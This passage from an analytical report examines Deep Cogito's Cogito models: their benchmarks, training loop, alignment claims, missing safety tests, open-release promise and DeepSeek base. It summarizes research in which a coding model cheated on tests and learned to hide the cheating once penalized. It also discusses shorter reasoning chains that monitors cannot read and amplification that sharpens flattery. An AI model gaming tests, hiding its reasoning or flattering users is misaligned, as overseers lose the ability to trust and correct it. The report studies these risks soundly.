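No Cogito model newer than v2.1 seems to have appeared. The model directory LLM Reference, last checked in June 2026, lists v2.1 as the latest of ten Cogito models, after five from April 2025 and four from July. The smaller editions of v2.1 that The Decoder said were planned had therefore not come out by then. When Deep Cogito announced its new funding in August, it still only intended to release more open models.

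Cogito v2.1 is no longer close to the best American open-weight model, even allowing for differences in how the companies tested their models. SemiAnalysis lists NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, another American open-weight model, at 87.0% on GPQA Diamond, 26.7% on Humanity's Last Exam and 70.7% on SWE-bench Verified.

There is no current overall score for v2.1. Artificial Analysis' *Cogito v2.1* lists the model's specifications but no result on the firm's Intelligence Index. On its Japanese-language page, the firm explains that there is no public API, an online service through which it could run the model. The nearest stand-in is R1 0528, which the previous Cogito model was supposed to match. Artificial Analysis estimates R1 0528's index score at 13, below the median of 19 for open models of similar size. In Epoch AI's ranking, R1 0528 was 7th of 119 models when it came out and is now 123rd of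 247.

GPQA Diamond, one of the three tests in the table on which v2.1 beat the Qwen model, has also become much less useful. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the test from its index in September 2026 because leading models were scoring close to the maximum. Epoch AI puts the best score at 97%.

### Evidence about the training loop

The early Cogito models beat Meta's official versions of the same base models on many tests, and outside researchers found one of them both accurate and efficient. So Deep Cogito's post-training worked. It is much harder to tell whether the loop was responsible, because the two companies also used different data and different amounts of computation, and Deep Cogito trained later, when better techniques and examples were available.

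Ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce gains of a similar size. Cognition, the American company behind the coding agent Devin, used it on Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model that its developers had already trained extensively for coding. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the model's score on FrontierCode, a software benchmark, rose from 44.2% to 50.0%, and that its scores on three other coding benchmarks rose by 4.5 to 5.8 points. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, but a six-point lead over an official model, such as Cogito 70B's on MMLU, doesn't require a new kind of self-improvement.

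The closest available comparison between rounds is of the two 671B models, both built on DeepSeek's base model. The July model scored 76.0% on GPQA Diamond and the November model scored 77.7%, a difference of three or four questions out of 198. Deep Cogito has not disclosed the number of cycles, so this small gain on one test could mean that the loop is levelling off, or that the company spent those months improving other things, such as coding and long conversations.

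Scores from different releases don't reliably show whether Deep Cogito's models improved. On MMLU in standard mode, the first 70B model scored 91.7%, while the much larger 671B model released in July scored 87.6%. Different test settings are a more likely explanation than the models getting worse as they grew.

A proper test would give two copies of one base model the same questions and the same computing budget. One copy would go through the loop and the other through standard reinforcement learning, with a fresh set of questions after each cycle. If the loop works as Deep Cogito describes, its copy should pull further ahead each cycle. The experiment would be affordable at the 8B size, and Deep Cogito, which had run more than a thousand training experiments by July 2025, may already have much of the data.

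## What Arora and the company say about safety and open release

Deep Cogito has published much more about its models' abilities than about their safety. Its public statements on safety are limited to a claim about its training method, a remark on supervising smarter systems, and an investor's paraphrase of Arora. The company has been more definite about open release, promising in 2025 to give away every model it creates.

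### Statements on safety

In its launch post of 8 April 2025, Deep Cogito called IDA "an alignment strategy which is not upper bounded by overseer intelligence". In safety research, alignment means that a system's aims match those of the people it works for. The company also called IDA an "alignment strategy for superintelligence" in the model card (the documentation published with a model) for *cogito-v1-preview-qwen-14B*.

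On 31 July 2025, Deep Cogito wrote that it would need "techniques that can reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than humans". It gave this as an example in parentheses, without naming a technique or reporting progress towards one, and did not return to the subject in its November post on v2.1.

The closest thing to a statement of Arora's own view is a paraphrase by Agarwal from 26 August 2026, which doesn't quote Arora directly on the subject. According to Agarwal, Arora argues that human oversight will soon be insufficient because, once models are much smarter than their supervisors, alignment techniques that depend on human judgment will start to generalize in ways nobody can inspect. Agarwal adds that it matters whether the leading models are open and where companies build them, but it is unclear whether this is Arora's conclusion or Agarwal's.

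The company's posts and press coverage of it contain no statement from Arora on catastrophic risk or regulation. They also contain no response to *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development.

### Whether IDA is an alignment method

Many engineers use "alignment" loosely, for any training that turns a base model into a useful assistant. Arora seems to have used it this way. According to Agarwal, Arora planned to make Llama 3 as good as GPT-4 through better alignment, which is a goal about ability. VentureBeat reported that at the launch he presented IDA as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it towards the preferred ones. Deep Cogito compared the two methods on speed and scalability.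 If "alignment strategy" only means effective post-training, the early benchmark results support the claim.

The word means more in the research that the company took its method from. In Christiano's loop, the aims of the person directing it shape the training signal in every round. His safety argument requires amplification to preserve alignment, and the person's role is a large part of the reason to hope that it does.

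In Deep Cogito's account, the model's own extra computation replaces the person. More computation can make a model better at whatever it already tends to do. For example, a model with a slight habit of telling users what they want to hear may find more persuasive ways to flatter them when it has longer to think. If the judge of its answers shares the habit, distillation then trains the model to flatter users that well without the extra thinking. This loop can make a model more capable without preserving its aims, and ordinary benchmarks would not reveal the problem, because the model's mathematics scores could rise the whole time.

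In Christiano's loop, the model begins with random answers and learns from the person, while Deep Cogito starts from base models, which lack the training that Meta and Alibaba add to make their official versions decline dangerous requests. Most of the caution in a Cogito model therefore has to come from Deep Cogito's own post-training, including any refusals that happen to be in its synthetic data.

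The best reply is that people can shape a training loop without answering every question in it. Deep Cogito paid for human data, which may carry human judgment into the training. Process supervision could do so too, if people wrote the standard for judging each step. Better reasoning may also help a model apply its instructions. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), for example, a model criticized and rewrote its own answers according to a short list of written principles, then trained on the rewritten versions and became less harmful. The rewriting was a form of amplification and the training a form of distillation, both applied to the model's behavior.

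Deep Cogito's loop could therefore be an alignment method, but Anthropic's model had written principles to apply, and Deep Cogito has not published an equivalent. The company explains process supervision as a way to stop models from "meandering", which is an efficiency goal. SiliconANGLE writes that the feedback in the company's reinforcement learning comes from a second neural network. If so, how well human judgment reaches the model depends on how the company trained that network. Arora would also find this reply hard to use, because it relies on human data and human standards, and Agarwal paraphrases him as expecting that kind of judgment to stop working.

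### Safety testing

The three release posts report scores for knowledge, mathematics, coding and similar skills, but no safety tests. The closest result to a safety test is a score on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions that can show how often a model makes things up. Neither the posts nor the 14B model's card, which mostly explains how to run the model, contains a safety policy or describes how the models respond to dangerous requests. Deep Cogito may have run safety tests without publishing them.

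Other developers of open models have published such tests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what a malicious user could do with the weights (parameters). Meta's model cards for Llama also describe safety tests, but those results don't apply to a Cogito model, because Deep Cogito starts from the base model and trains it differently.

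Deep Cogito has only a handful of people, so expecting it to match OpenAI's testing program would be unfair. Its 2025 models probably added little danger, since they were about as capable as DeepSeek models that anyone could already download. But that argument will no longer hold if Deep Cogito's models surpass other open models, as the company plans.

### Less reasoning to read

Reading a model's reasoning chain is one of the few ways to see how it reached an answer, and Deep Cogito's method may make the chain less informative. To the extent that a model learns to guess its conclusions, its reasoning steps move from text anyone can read into parameters researchers can only partly interpret.

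If training has removed only dead ends, a shorter chain of reasoning is an improvement because it is easier to check than thousands of words. But an overseer can't tell from a short chain whether the model skipped useless steps or took important ones silently. The first Cogito models probably did little of their reasoning silently, judging by the 70B model's weaker one-word answers in Dauner and Socher's test.

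Feedback on the reasoning chain can also change what a model writes there. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Their model was learning to write code and sometimes cheated on the tests that scored its work, often stating its plan in its reasoning. When the researchers penalized it for such thoughts, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. Deep Cogito penalizes wasted steps, not admissions of cheating, so its models won't necessarily learn to hide cheating. But a model penalized for digressions may also leave out its doubts and the alternatives it rejected, which an overseer would want to read.

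The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods can't yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If the same is true of Cogito models, much of this ability would come from the base models rather than from Deep Cogito's loop. Neither study is evidence about Cogito models unless it included one. Researchers could test them, because anyone can download the models and read their full reasoning, whereas some companies with closed models show users only a summary.

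### What the open-release promise covers

Deep Cogito wrote in July 2025 that "All models we create will be open sourced," a sentence VentureBeat had quoted at the launch in April. Taken literally, this promise would include any superintelligence the company creates. In its July acknowledgements, the company thanked its investors for supporting its vision of "open-source general superintelligence".

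So far the company has released parameters and little else. Besides the missing training data and code, the European Open Source AI Index found no datasheet describing the data behind v2.1. The index's entry has mistakes, including a description of Deep Cogito as Snowflake, an unrelated company, but Deep Cogito's own Hugging Face profile also listed no public datasets in June 2026. According to the index, DeepSeek, which developed the base model, has disclosed only that the model's pretraining data comes to 14.8 trillion tokens in Chinese and English.

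The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, also asks AI developers to release their training code and detailed information about their data. By that standard the Cogito models are open-weight, the term Deep Cogito used for v2.1.

The licenses vary with the base model. Models built on Llama allow commercial use, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users needs a separate license from Meta. VentureBeat reported that these terms applied to all the first models, but the 14B model, which is built on Qwen, has the more permissive Apache 2.0 license. VentureBeat wrote that the second set had "a mix of limited and fully open licensing terms". Cogito v2.1, which is among the company's largest models, has the least restrictive license, the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice.

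The company's custom models are harder to reconcile with the promise. A model trained on a customer's internal data can reproduce parts of that data, so few customers would let anyone publish it. The promise might still hold on a narrow reading, because SiliconANGLE describes a platform on which customers develop the models, and "we create" would then exclude those models. But Agarwal credits Deep Cogito with training Zscaler's products and measures of success into the weights, which suggests that the company is at least a joint creator. Deep Cogito does not address the question in its release posts, which all came out before its customers were publicly known.

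The wording has also weakened. Deep Cogito did not repeat the promise in its November 2025 post, and in August 2026 SiliconANGLE reported only that the company planned to release new open-source models, which it could do while keeping its best work private.

### The dispute over the DeepSeek base

Deep Cogito called v2.1 the best open-weight model "by a US company". The Decoder put the phrase in quotation marks in its headline and pointed out that the model was fine-tuned from a Chinese one.

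Deep Cogito had acknowledged this in a footnote, which dates the DeepSeek base to November 2024. The Decoder inferred from the date that the base was a model called R1-Lite, since DeepSeek did not release V3 until December. But V3 is much more likely, because it has the same 671 billion parameters and the European index lists it as the base, so the footnote's date is probably wrong.

The claim is accurate about who released the model but misleading about who did most of the work. DeepSeek did the pretraining, which gives a model most of its knowledge. Agarwal complains that people dismiss the company's models as "just a fine-tune", and responds that the company forked Llama and continued pretraining it. That defense may not apply to v2.1, since the footnote mentions only post-training after the fork.

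The base could also affect who is allowed to buy the model. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they called the trend a security risk and recommended barring such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. Cogito v2.1 could fall under either recommendation, depending on whether a rule classified models by the company that released them or by the origin of their base. The same would apply to any custom model that Deep Cogito builds on a Chinese base for a customer with government contracts.

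### Releasing a system that improves itself

The case for open release is strong for models like the current ones. Dauner and Socher could measure the first models' energy use because they could run them. A customer can run a model on its own machines, store its data there and keep using the model if Deep Cogito changes its terms or closes. Small teams get a capable model without paying for the training.

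Open release does less to address the worry that Agarwal attributes to Arora. If alignment generalizes in ways nobody can inspect, publishing the parameters gives more people access to them, but none of those people can fully interpret them. Publication would help research on interpreting the parameters, but a closed company could provide some of the same benefit by giving outside researchers access.

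The main argument against open release is that a developer can't withdraw or repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded, as it could with a model it hosts, if it discovers a dangerous flaw. Users can also remove a model's refusals with a modest amount of fine-tuning. Self-improvement adds to the problem because someone else could start their next cycle from a released model, without the original developer's safeguards. Deep Cogito reduces this risk by keeping its training code private, but the public then gets the weights without the data and code that would help outsiders judge how the company made the model.

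Deep Cogito has also stated no exceptions to its promise. On 30 July 2025, the day before Deep Cogito's post, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that his company would have to be careful about what it open sourced. Meta had done more than almost any other company to make open-weight models common, and Deep Cogito had built most of its models on Meta's. Deep Cogito could test each model for dangerous abilities before releasing it and still keep most of its promise, but it has not described any test result that would lead it to withhold a model.

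In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Meta researchers Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster argue that self-improving AI is a dangerous goal and may take a long time to achieve. They would rather developers train AI to be good at doing research with people, from choosing ideas to running experiments, so that both become more capable. Deep Cogito already works partly this way, since its staff still design the training procedure. But its goal is different, because it wants a training signal that human ability doesn't limit.

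Weston and Foerster expect collaboration between people and AI to be faster as well as safer. That is plausible while AI can't do the research alone, but less so as it takes over more of the work. If people become the slowest part of research, a company that leaves them out may get ahead. Weston and Foerster's safety argument doesn't depend on speed. Researchers who help choose the experiments are more likely to notice that a model's aims are changing than people who see only the finished model.
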